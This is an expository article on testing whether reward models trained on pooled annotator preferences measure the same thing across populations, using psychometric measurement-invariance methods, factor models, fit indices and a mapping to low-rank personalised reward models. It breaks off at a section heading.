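# Testing whether learned preference representations mean the same thing across annotator populations

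## Reward models and the question of shared meaning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts. Developers of AI assistants train it on the judgments of many people, called annotators, and then tune a language model to produce responses that score higher. Annotators differ in country, language, age and outlook, and any group that shares such a trait is an annotator population. Developers usually train one reward model on the judgments of all populations together, which is called pooled training. This treats identical choices as evidence of the same thing, whichever population they come from.

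Psychologists who compare questionnaire scores between countries make a similar assumption, called measurement invariance, which they can test statistically. It holds when people with the same underlying attitude answer alike, whatever group they belong to. Researchers could apply the test to the representations inside a reward model to find out whether "the better response" means the same thing to the populations that annotated its training data.

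### How human feedback trains a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally tune the language model against the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final tuning, and it later trained ChatGPT with slightly modified methods. Training now involves many more rounds, and developers can use programs to check answers in mathematics or code and reward them accordingly. Preference data still shape style and other qualities that programs can't check. AI-generated preferences work about as well as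 human ones in academic work, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and chooses the better response. Suppose the prompt is "I lost my job yesterday. What now?" One response might explain the rules for unemployment benefit, while the other acknowledges the shock and offers comfort. Some interfaces let annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred.

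To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that every response has an unobserved strength and that the stronger response wins more often, though not always:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it about 0.88. Because the probabilities depend only on differences, adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as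 probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons.

The reward itself comes from a language model with a small addition. The language model represents a prompt and response internally as an embedding φ(x, y), a long vector of numbers, which developers usually read off at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). On top of it they place the reward head, a vector w of the same length, and the reward is the weighted sum of the two:

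r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the embedding has 4,096 entries. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show what this form implies for a comparison between two responses. Let Δ be the embedding of the first response minus that of the second. The difference in reward is then w · Δ, so a preference amounts to a direction in the embedding space. The model predicts that the first response wins if Δ points along w and loses if Δ points the opposite way.

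Once w is in place, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, because an optimiser without one tends to exploit flaws in the reward. They maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is its starting version, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the two differ in what they would write, and β sets the price of the difference. Whatever w gets wrong about people's wishes becomes part of the target.

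### What pooled training takes for granted

None of these formulas includes a term for the annotator. As Raj (2026) explains in *PEBS*, the pooled likelihood drops the index that records who gave each judgment, so the reward model fits an average rater who may not correspond to any individual rater.

Annotators can interpret the word "helpful" differently. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not set out to define the term and mostly let crowdworkers interpret it "as they see fit". That was reasonable for a study of training techniques, but it leaves open what the crowdworkers were judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position*, a paper for the International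 Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that some annotators may look for information, others for emotional support, and others for advice they can act on.

Suppose that half of the annotators comparing responses to the message about the lost job read "helpful" as informative, and the other half read it as emotionally supportive. The first group chooses the benefit rules nine times out of ten, and the second chooses the words of comfort just as often. The pooled choices split evenly, so the best-fitting reward difference between the two responses is zero. A developer who looks only at the scores would think the two responses were equally good, although nearly every annotator had a clear favourite.

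Agreement can hide the same problem. If annotators compare a reply giving the benefit rules with a curt "Find another job", both halves may well choose the rules, one half because they contain more facts and the other because the curt reply is cold. Their different reasons lead to different choices only when a comparison sets facts against warmth, and a reward model fitted mostly to the easy comparisons has little evidence for predicting those choices.

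Pooled training therefore assumes that everyone judges responses along the same latent dimensions (unobserved qualities such as informativeness or warmth) and that a single vector w can weight those dimensions for everyone. Few researchers would say this is literally true of people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that change human judgments, and it notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference. Lambert's open questions for the field include how many people it takes to represent a population and whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as signal.

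Some methods do give each person a reward function of their own, but they relax the assumption only in part. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from the observation that a single reward head cannot separate the values a population shares from those that vary between individuals. Their method, like the earlier Low-Rank Reward Modeling on which it builds, writes the reward for user u as

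r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · V w_u

The columns of V are a small number of reward directions, and w_u records how much user u cares about each. Two users can differ in how much they value warmth, but the model uses the same V for everyone. A user who judges by a quality for which V has no direction does not fit the model, and the fitting procedure does not check whether users from different populations share one V.

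### Dimensions, weights and positions

Suppose annotators in countries A and B see the same comparisons, and those in A choose the comforting response far more often. Three questions about this gap are easy to confuse.

Annotators in the two countries may judge responses on different dimensions. In A, people may regard comfort and practical advice as separate qualities, so an annotator's liking for one only weakly predicts their liking for the other. In B, people may treat both as a single quality, something like being looked after. A "warmth" scale that makes sense in A would then have no counterpart in B, and comparing the two countries on it would have no clear meaning.

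Even if the dimensions are the same in both countries, they may carry different weight in the answers. Two annotators, one from each country, could want warmth from an assistant to exactly the same degree but choose different responses when asked which is more "helpful". If people in A consider warmth part of being "helpful", the annotator there chooses the comforting response. If people in B would call that response kind but use "helpful" only for whatever solves a problem, the annotator there chooses the response that explains the benefit rules.

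Finally, the countries may hold different positions on the dimensions. For example, people in A and B may understand "helpful" in the same way, but people in A may want more warmth on average. In that case, the choices reflect a real difference in values, and a developer who wants to serve both countries has reason to preserve it.

The weight that may differ between A and B is a property of the question put to the annotators. It measures how strongly a given wish shows up in the answer. Papers on personalised reward models also use "weight" for w_u, the degree to which a user cares about a direction. This second quantity describes a person, so it corresponds to a position.

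Counting annotators' choices cannot show whether they disagree because their values differ or because they interpret the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalisation may be appropriate where people differ in their values, whereas a difference in interpretation is a reason to improve the annotation task. They also point out that checking annotators for consistency does not help with differences in interpretation. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently while judging a different quality from the one the developer had in mind.

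### Factors, indicators and the test from psychology

Psychologists can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask several questions whose answers should all depend on it. The answers are indicators, which are observed variables used to measure something unobserved. Researchers assume that an unobserved variable, called a factor, explains why the answers vary together. For example, if people who agree with one statement about caring for the weak also tend to agree with four similar statements, a factor we might call compassion would explain the pattern. In human feedback, a rating or a choice in one comparison can serve as an indicator, and an annotator's desire for warmth can serve as a factor.

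Comparing groups by their answers requires the indicators to have the same relation to the factor in each group. Users of the WISC-V, an intelligence test for children, score a child against norms from the general population. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* examines whether those norms apply equally to subgroups, since a test should show a difference between two people only where they differ in the attribute it measures. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* describes the corresponding assumption in opinion surveys, which is that two respondents with the same opinion will pick the same answer category. The article also cites a cross-cultural study of perceived control in which it was not clear that the concept had one meaning. An "external locus of control", roughly the belief that outside forces govern one's life, had a negative connotation in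 individualistic cultures and a positive one in collectivistic cultures.

The same difficulty can arise within one group over time. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe research on soldiers who answered a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relation between the soldiers' stress and their answers had changed so much that the researchers considered it virtually impossible to compare the two sets of scores. They recommended treating the earlier and later scores as measures of two separate things.

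For decades, psychologists studied whether factors stay the same across groups without a standard procedure for testing it. In 1971 the statistician Karl Jöreskog gave the first thorough discussion of how to test this by fitting a factor model to several groups, and in 1993 William Meredith formally set out the forms of invariance and what each allows a researcher to conclude. The procedure is now routine in the major statistical packages. Exact invariance rarely holds, and Van De Schoot and colleagues add that many researchers ignore the issue and compare group averages anyway.

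### How far the field has got

AI researchers have taken up the idea of measurement invariance but have barely tested for it so far. Ghafouri and colleagues name several checks that could detect diverging interpretations in human feedback, including factor analysis across populations, interviews with annotators, and analysis of differential item functioning, which looks for individual questions that groups answer differently even when their factor values are equal. In their own experiments, they study how consistently annotators repeat a judgment. No published study appears to have run the full sequence of invariance tests on a reward model's embeddings.

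The closest precedent, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), analyzed people's ratings directly. It applied a five-factor model to hate speech annotations and compared annotators older and younger than 33. The link between factors and ratings was consistent across the two age groups. The model fit significantly worse only when the variation unexplained by the factors also had to be equal across groups, and follow-up analyses traced this to two subscales, violence tendency and groundless accusation. The study concluded that the age groups did not show invariance on this strictest criterion.

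The dimensions in a reward model are directions among thousands of numbers learned in training, whereas a questionnaire can start with named factors and subscales. Annotators typically judge whichever comparisons a developer needs, rather than answering a set of questions written to measure warmth or informativeness. Researchers who want to test whether a reward model's dimensions mean the same thing across annotator populations therefore have to decide first what will count as a factor and what as an indicator.

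## The multi-group factor model and the levels of invariance

Once researchers choose a factor and its indicators, they can specify how the two are related in each group and check which parts of the relation are the same. Suppose annotators in countries A and B rate, from 1 to 7, how much they want an AI assistant to do four things: acknowledge feelings, offer encouragement, ask how the user is coping, and keep a friendly tone. The four ratings are the indicators, and the factor is an annotator's desire for warmth.

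### The model and what it implies

For person i in group g, the multi-group factor model is

x_i = τ_g + Λ_g η_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the list of the person's answers (in the reward formulas, x is a prompt), and η_i is the person's value on the factor, or a list of values if there are several factors. The intercepts τ_g are the expected answers of someone whose factor value is zero. The loadings Λ_g are the changes in each expected answer when the factor rises by one unit. The residual ε_i is everything else that affects the answers, such as a quirk of one question or a lapse of attention. If "friendly tone" has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.7 in country A, an annotator there with a factor value of 1 has an expected rating of 4.7.

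Nobody can observe η, so researchers can't check this equation person by person. They can work out what it implies for the means and covariances of the answers, which they do observe. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give the standard result. Residuals average zero, so averaging the equation over everyone in group g leaves

μ_g = τ_g + Λ_g α_g

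where μ_g contains the mean answers and α_g is the group's mean on the factor. In the covariances, the intercepts drop out because they are constants. The model also assumes that residuals are unrelated to the factor, which removes the cross terms and leaves

Σ_g = Λ_g Ψ_g Λ_gᵀ + Θ_g

Σ_g contains the variances and covariances of the answers, Ψ_g those of the factors, and Θ_g those of the residuals (ᵀ marks a transposed matrix). Researchers usually assume that the residuals of different questions are unrelated, so that two answers vary together only because of the factor. With loadings of 0.7 and a factor variance of 1, the implied covariance between any two of the four ratings is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Software searches for the parameter values that bring the implied means and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones in all groups at once.

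In the equation for the means, higher ratings in B can come from a difference in position (α) or from a difference in how the questions work (τ or Λ). The intercepts, τ, appear only in this equation, so *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) insists that a study of covariances alone cannot show that group means are comparable.

### The definition of invariance and its four levels

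Meredith's general definition, which goes back to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh, does not depend on the factor model. Measurement is invariant if

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of answers. Two annotators who want warmth equally must have the same chance of giving each rating, whether they live in A or B. The definition allows the countries to differ in how much warmth people want on average. It also applies only to the grouping in question: as Meredith notes, invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance between age groups within each sex. By the same reasoning, a test between countries would not settle whether language groups inside a country are comparable.

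In the factor model with normally distributed residuals, the answers of people in group g with factor value η have mean τ_g + Λ_g η and covariance matrix Θ_g. The definition is therefore met if Λ, τ and Θ are all equal across groups. Researchers impose these equalities one at a time, because many comparisons need only some of them.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
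|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern: which indicators load on which factors | No numerical values |
| Metric | The pattern and the loadings Λ | Covariances and unstandardised regression slopes |
| Scalar | The pattern, Λ and the intercepts τ | Also factor means |
| Strict | The pattern, Λ, τ and the residual variances Θ | Also the spread of answers among people with equal factor values |

If comfort and advice are separate qualities only in country A, a model with two distinct factors fits only there, so configural invariance fails. If the pattern holds in both countries, the loadings may still differ, in which case one unit of the factor has a different effect on the answers in each.

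Equal loadings give the two countries the same unit. Researchers can then ask, for example, whether the desire for warmth rises with age more steeply in A than in B. Unequal intercepts don't disturb that comparison, since adding a constant to everyone's answers in one country leaves the slope unchanged. The constant does distort the country's mean, which is why comparing means requires equal intercepts too. If both loadings and intercepts are equal, the equation for the means reduces to

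μ_B − μ_A = Λ (α_B − α_A)

and every difference in mean answers comes from the factor.

Opinions differ on whether researchers also need equal residual variances (strict invariance). Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for them, because unequal variances don't directly affect comparisons of factor means or associations. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparability. Meredith requires it for fairness to individuals. For example, a university might admit applicants who score above 60, and two equally able applicants from different groups might both have an expected score of 55. If the residual standard deviation is 5 in one group and 10 in the other, their chances of admission are about 16% and 31%, even though the group means are comparable.

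### Why a factor needs an anchor

A factor has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every factor value and halving every loading leaves the product Λη unchanged, and so every predicted answer stays the same. Adding a constant d to every factor value and subtracting Λd from the intercepts also changes nothing observable. The zero point of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model is arbitrary in the same way.

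Researchers have to fix the factor's scale by convention. They can set one indicator's loading to 1, which gives the factor that indicator's unit, or set the factor's variance to 1. They usually also set the factor mean to zero. In the configural model they do this separately in each group, so the groups' scales are unrelated. Once they require equal loadings, they can fix the variance in one reference group and estimate it in the others. If they also require equal intercepts, they can do this with the mean too, and α_B then estimates how far B's factor mean is from A's.

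The link between the groups depends on anchors, which are indicators that researchers assume work the same way in every group. To find one, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, start with the indicator that has the highest loading and test whether its parameters are equal across groups. If they are not, they repeat the test with another indicator. This check matters because a wrong anchor makes indicators that do work the same way appear to differ across groups.

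In the warmth example, suppose people in countries A and B want the same amount of warmth on average, with a factor mean of zero in both. All four questions have a loading of 0.7 in both countries and an intercept of 4 in A. In B, three intercepts are also 4, but the fourth is 4.5, perhaps because the translation of "friendly tone" suggests ordinary politeness, which nearly everybody wants. The average of the four ratings is then 4 in A and 4.125 in B. Anyone who mistook the 0.125 gap for a difference in the factor would divide it by the loading and conclude that people in B want more warmth by 0.125 / 0.7, or about 0.18 standard deviations if the factor has a standard deviation of 1.

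Collecting more data makes this mistake more convincing. If each rating has a residual variance of 0.51, the average of the four ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.79. With 200 annotators per country, the false gap is about 1.6 standard errors and might be attributed to chance. With 1,000 per country, it is about 3.6 standard errors, and an ordinary significance test will usually be significant even though the populations do not differ.

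Now suppose a researcher uses "friendly tone" as the anchor. Its mean is 0.5 higher in B, and because the researcher has assumed equal intercepts for it, the model attributes the whole gap to the factor. The estimated factor difference becomes 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. At that factor value, the other three ratings should also be 0.5 higher in B. They aren't, so the model estimates an intercept of 3.5 for each of them in B. This makes it look as if those three questions are faulty and "friendly tone" is sound, when the reverse is true.

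Both accounts reproduce the observed means exactly, so comparing their fit cannot show which is correct. Researchers prefer the account with one deviant intercept to the one with three because they assume that most indicators work the same way in both groups. If every intercept were 0.5 higher in B, no test based on these four questions could reveal it, because a model with equal intercepts and a factor mean 0.71 higher in B would fit perfectly. The shift would then look like a real difference in values.

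### Partial invariance

In 1989, Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén proposed that researchers could compare groups without full equality if they identified the few parameters that differ and estimated those separately in each group, while keeping the rest equal. This is called partial invariance. In the example, a researcher who frees the intercept of "friendly tone" in country B and keeps the other three intercepts equal will correctly estimate a factor difference of zero. The "friendly tone" question still helps measure differences between people within each country, but it no longer affects the comparison of country means. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (1993), Reise, Widaman and Pugh treated full or partial invariance as the way to put mood ratings from Minnesota and China on a common scale.

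A common rule requires at least two indicators per factor to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. One would be enough to set the scale, but its invariance could not be tested, because any difference in it could be mistaken for a difference in the factor. A second indicator provides a check because the two should imply the same factor difference, although they may also agree because both are biased in the same direction. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient for sound comparisons, and a more recent set of detailed simulations in which it was sufficient under various conditions.

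A factor model can show partial invariance across separate groups and still fail when the groups are combined. Meredith analyzed the scores of 86 women and 71 men, about 53 years old, on 12 cognitive tests. A three-factor model that let the sexes differ only through the factors fitted poorly (p = 0.002), but allowing some intercepts to differ as well gave an acceptable fit (p = 0.18). When Meredith analyzed the sexes as one group, the three-factor model failed (p = 0.005) and a fourth factor was needed, which was "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences".

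An extra factor appears because shifted intercepts create covariance. Suppose two questions each have an intercept 0.5 higher in country B, and half of the annotators come from each country. In the combined data, people from B tend to give higher answers to both questions, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 to the covariance between them even if everyone wants the same amount of warmth. An analyst who does not know where the annotators live could mistake this covariance for another dimension of preference.

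A single shifted intercept is harder to notice. Meredith proved conditions under which the separate groups' factor model also holds in the combined population. For two groups, these conditions imply that at most one indicator can have a shifted intercept, and only if the groups' factor means are equal. In the "friendly tone" example, only one intercept is shifted and the factor means are equal. The shift adds 0.0625 to the variance of one residual in the combined data, and the one-factor model fits perfectly. A good fit to pooled data is therefore not evidence that the intercepts are equal.

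### How researchers decide whether a level holds

Each level adds restrictions to the one before, so the fit can only stay the same or get worse. Researchers have to judge whether any loss of fit is greater than chance would explain, and whether it is large enough to matter.

The oldest rule uses the chi-square statistic (χ²), which is the discrepancy between the observed and model-implied means and covariances, multiplied by the sample size. If the added restrictions are true, the increase in χ² follows a known distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions. For four indicators of one factor, equal loadings add three restrictions rather than four, because one loading is already used to set the scale. Equal intercepts add a net three, because they impose four restrictions but free the factor mean in the second group.

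A test that multiplies misfit by sample size will reject almost any exact equality if the sample is large enough. A small inequality in the loadings that adds 2 to the expected χ² increase with 400 people adds 20 with 4,000. The critical value for three restrictions is about 7.8 in both cases, so the test will usually retain equality in the smaller study and reject it in the larger one. Many researchers therefore rely on indices that are less sensitive to sample size.

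The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the misfit of a baseline model, in which all indicators are unrelated, the factor model removes:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df stands for the degrees of freedom and the subscript 0 marks the baseline model. A value of 1 means no misfit beyond chance. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better:

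RMSEA = √( G (χ² − df) / (df · N) )

where G is the number of groups and N the total number of people. Both formulas replace a negative χ² − df with zero. Researchers often report a further index, the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which summarises the gaps between observed and implied correlations.

By the most common convention, a level fails if CFI drops by more than 0.010 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 compared with the previous level. Chen (2007) proposed these cut-offs in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, after simulating groups with known differences and recording how the indices responded. In the simulations, the indices changed less when the groups were of unequal size, so a population that supplies few annotators could differ substantially with little effect on the overall fit. When all the differences ran in one direction,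 the loss of fit did not grow steadily with the share of indicators affected. Part of the reason is identification, since the model can attribute a shift shared by most indicators to a difference in the factor.

Other simulations led to a much stricter rule. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) generated data known to be non-invariant and found that a cutoff of 0.002 for the change in CFI worked well in general. A drop of 0.005 would therefore pass under the usual convention but fail under this rule.

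Having many groups creates a different difficulty, because some apparent differences will arise by chance. Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023), in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, studied a depression questionnaire in 16 groups defined by age, gender, race and education. These groups form 120 pairs, and each pair can differ in every loading and intercept. They cite research suggesting that the 0.01 rule may be too strict when there are many groups, and they used an approximate method instead of requiring exact equality.

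Ordered answers, such as "never", "sometimes" and "always", make the cut-offs even less dependable. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* (2023) reviews simulations with such answers. With 1,000 people, strict limits of 0.002 for CFI and 0.007 for RMSEA could detect large differences that affected at least a fifth of the indicators. With 300 people, both limits missed some large differences even when these affected 30% of the indicators. In line with such results, *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions* (2026), which compares university students in Chile and Ecuador, uses 0.010 and 0.015 as rough guides and considers them alongside χ² tests and the individual parameters.

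### When answers come in ordered categories

The factor model assumes answers on a continuous scale, but annotators usually pick from a few options. Psychometricians therefore assume that each person has an unobserved continuous response, which follows the factor model, and that thresholds divide it into categories. Someone whose response to "Crying makes me feel better" lies above the upper threshold answers "extremely true for me", and someone just below it gives the middle answer. Thresholds replace intercepts, so scalar invariance requires equal loadings and thresholds.

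Unequal residual variances don't affect group means when answers are continuous, but they do when answers are categorical. Suppose two groups have the same average underlying response, well above a threshold, and one has a larger residual variance. More of that group's members will fall below the threshold, so its mean score will be lower even though the factor means are equal.

Tse and colleagues measured the effect by simulating groups of 100, 200 and 500 people who answered ten questions with two, five or seven options. Loadings and thresholds were equal across groups, so scalar invariance held, but up to three questions had a larger residual variance in one group. They generated 2,500 data sets for each condition and compared the groups' mean scores. When the factor means were equal, a test at the 5% level should have been significant in 5% of data sets. In the worst conditions, it was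 significant in about 18% of data sets with two options and 19.5% with seven. Real differences also became harder to detect. With two-option questions, the chance of detecting a modest one fell from 73% to 28%.

Estimating factor means avoids the problem if the questions have at least three options. The scalar model is not enough for two-option questions, because yes-or-no answers show only how often the underlying response crosses a single threshold. That frequency depends on the distance between the average response and the threshold, divided by the standard deviation. If 31% of a group say yes, the average may lie 0.5 below the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, or 1.0 below it with a standard deviation of 2. With three options there are two thresholds, and if the distance between them is the same in both groups, it gives a common unit for measuring the groups' averages and standard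 deviations. Two-option questions have no such unit, so the model must also hold residual variances equal across groups.

| Type of answer | To compare mean scores | To compare factor means |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Scalar invariance | Scalar or partial scalar invariance |
| Three or more ordered options | Strict invariance | Scalar or partial scalar invariance |
| Two options | Strict invariance | Strict or partial strict invariance |

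When Tse and colleagues compared factor means from two-option questions using only the scalar model, the false positive rate reached 30%, and the software found a solution in fewer than 51% of the data sets. The partial strict model, with the correct residual variances free, kept the rate near 5%. Residual variances need the same attention in preference data, because a choice between two responses is a two-option answer.

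Applied researchers often skip the necessary test of strict invariance. Tse and colleagues examined 31 articles from 2017 and 2018 that used the multi-group model with ordered answers, and only 13 tested it. Some software makes the issue easy to overlook, because common maximum likelihood methods for categorical answers fix the residual variance at the same value for everyone and so assume equality from the start.

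### Reading a published test

*Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* (Booth, Moreno-Agostino and Fitzsimons, 2023) applies these rules to data from 6,947 pairs of British parents and 17-year-olds. Both had completed a questionnaire about the adolescent, with answers scored 0, 1 or 2. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether parents report fewer problems than adolescents do, a comparison that makes sense only if the parent and adolescent versions of the questionnaire measure the same thing.

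The questionnaire should have five factors, but a five-factor model fitted poorly for parents (CFI 0.854) and for adolescents (0.831). Booth and colleagues therefore tested each scale separately, and they dropped the hyperactivity scale because one factor could not describe it well. The emotion scale, which has five items, gave these results:

| Model for the emotion scale | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
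| Configural | 0.968 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Metric | 0.967 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Scalar | 0.883 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Partial scalar | 0.962 | 0.048 | 0.034 |

The same one-factor pattern fits both groups well. Requiring equal loadings lowers CFI by only 0.001, so the items are related to emotional symptoms about equally strongly in both versions. Requiring equal intercepts lowers CFI by 0.084, more than eight times the conventional limit of 0.010, and raises RMSEA by 0.036, so equal intercepts are clearly untenable. After Booth and colleagues freed two intercepts, CFI was only 0.005 below that of the metric model. They accepted this result under the 0.010 limit, though it would have failed the 0.002 limit of Meade and colleagues.

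The two freed items account for 1.12 of the 1.58 points, or about 70%, of the raw gap between parents and adolescents summed over the five items. On "many worries", parents averaged 0.55 and adolescents 1.07. On "nervous or clingy in new situations", parents averaged 0.45, while adolescents, who read "I am nervous in new situations", averaged 1.05. The gaps on the other three items, about headaches, unhappiness and fears, were between 0.06 and 0.20.

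Booth and colleagues suggest that "clingy" may give the parents' item a different connotation, especially for a 17-year-old. Wording is a weaker explanation for the item on worry, which is almost the same in both versions. Parents may not see much of their children's worrying. The statistics identify which items behave differently, but explaining why requires other evidence.

Other scales in the study required more judgment. On the peer problems scale, constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by 0.017, more than the stated limit of 0.010, but RMSEA rose by only 0.006, and Booth and colleagues went on to test the intercepts. They also accepted a partial scalar model for helpful behaviour, although CFI had dropped by 0.012. None of the four scales reached full scalar invariance.

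The exact figures should be read with some caution because the main models treated three-point answers as continuous. The multi-group test also assumes independent groups (an assumption Perdomo (2011) examined in a master's thesis), but each parent here is paired with their own child. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop in CFI as large as 0.084.

With the two intercepts free, Booth and colleagues still found that parents reported fewer emotional symptoms than the adolescents did, by 0.42 on a standardised scale. That estimate assumes that the anchor items (headaches, unhappiness and fears) are comparable between parents and adolescents. If worry and nervousness were the comparable items instead, the estimated gap would be considerably wider.

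## How preference data become a factor model

The parents and adolescents in the British study answered a fixed set of questions, so the units of analysis were people and the indicators were questions. A preference dataset contains prompts, responses, choices and sometimes the identity of each annotator, and researchers can arrange these in several ways. Factors explain variation between units, so they describe how people differ if the units are people, and how responses differ if the units are responses.

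Luo and colleagues, for example, looked for dimensions of preference with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to embedding differences, so each data point was a comparison. In one reward model, a single direction predicted the preferred response in 96% of test cases about humour and entertainment. The embedding evidently encodes humour, but the result does not show that some people want more humour than others, because the analysis ignores who made each choice.

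Researchers could look for invariance between annotator populations with three designs:

| Design | Units | Indicators | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator design | Annotators | Choices in comparisons that all of them judge | What people want from a response |
| Response design | Responses | Ratings of several qualities | What responses are like in the raters' eyes |
| Reward-head design | None, only one reward head per population | None | The average preference of each population |

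### From a low-rank reward model to a factor model

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a personalised reward model that closely resembles the annotator design. It adapts a method from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response. If tastes follow a few common patterns, this table is roughly the product of two much smaller ones, one containing each user's weights and the other each response's scores. There are too many possible responses to list, so *LoRe* computes the scores from an existing reward model's embedding. It leaves the embedding unchanged and fits K reward directions together with a weight vector for every user. For a new user, it keeps the directions and fits only the weights.

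With the directions as the columns of V, the model says that annotator i, judging comparison j with embedding difference Δ_j, has

log-odds_ij = Δ_j · V w_i

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the first response's reward minus the second's.

Eldagla and colleagues split each annotator's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, w_i = w̄ + δ_i. Neither paper relates its model to measurement invariance, but the connection takes one line of algebra. Substituting the split gives

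log-odds_ij = Δ_j · V w̄ + (VᵀΔ_j) · δ_i

The first term depends only on the comparison. The second multiplies K numbers that belong to the comparison by K numbers that belong to the annotator. This is the structure of a factor model:

| Factor model | Low-rank reward model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept τ_j | Δ_j · V w̄ | How strongly an annotator with average weights favours the first response |
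| Loadings λ_j | VᵀΔ_j | How far the first response exceeds the second along each direction |
| Factor values η_i | δ_i | How annotator i's wishes depart from the average |

As with other ordered answers, we can assume an unobserved continuous variable, τ_j + λ_j · η_i + ε_ij, where the residual ε_ij is random, and suppose that the annotator chooses the first response when this variable is above zero. If ε_ij follows the standard logistic distribution, the probability of that choice exactly matches the Bradley–Terry model. The reward directions don't have to be linear in the embedding. Bose and colleagues describe a version in which a small neural network computes the K scores, and the loadings are the differences between the two responses' scores.

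Now suppose that populations A and B share V. Let w̄ be the average weights in A, so that δ averages zero there, and let α_B be the average of δ in B. If Λ contains the loadings of all comparisons, the average unobserved responses differ by

μ_B − μ_A = Λ α_B

This is the equation for scalar invariance. Fitting one V to both populations therefore assumes equal loadings and intercepts before testing either. Under this assumption, the populations can differ only in the distribution of δ, meaning their average wishes and how those wishes vary and correlate.

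To illustrate this restriction, suppose V has one direction for warmth and one for information. In A, the average weight is 0.5 on warmth and 1 on information. People in B want more warmth, with an average weight of 1, but care about information as much as people in A do, so its average weight is also 1.

| Comparison (first response against second) | Difference in warmth | Difference in information | Log-odds in A | Log-odds in B |
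|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting words against the benefit rules | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full benefit rules against a vague summary in the same tone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rules with a kind opening against the rules alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The log-odds are for an annotator with average weights in each country. The gaps between B and A are 1, 0 and 0.5, proportional to the loadings on warmth (2, 0 and 1). A real difference in how much warmth people want must produce this pattern.

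To check the pattern, researchers need annotators in both countries to judge the same comparisons. If each comparison had only one annotator, researchers couldn't tell whether an unusual judgment came from the comparison or the person. Eldagla and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built artificial test data. If they had written separate responses for each simulated user, a single direction encoding which user a response was written for could have predicted every choice. They therefore had all the simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

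The derivation depends only on the form of LoRe. LoRe's published accuracies are a poor guide to how well that form fits people's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, which let the model identify the rejected ones from their formatting. When they corrected this, accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98% to 59%.

### How a shared V can fail

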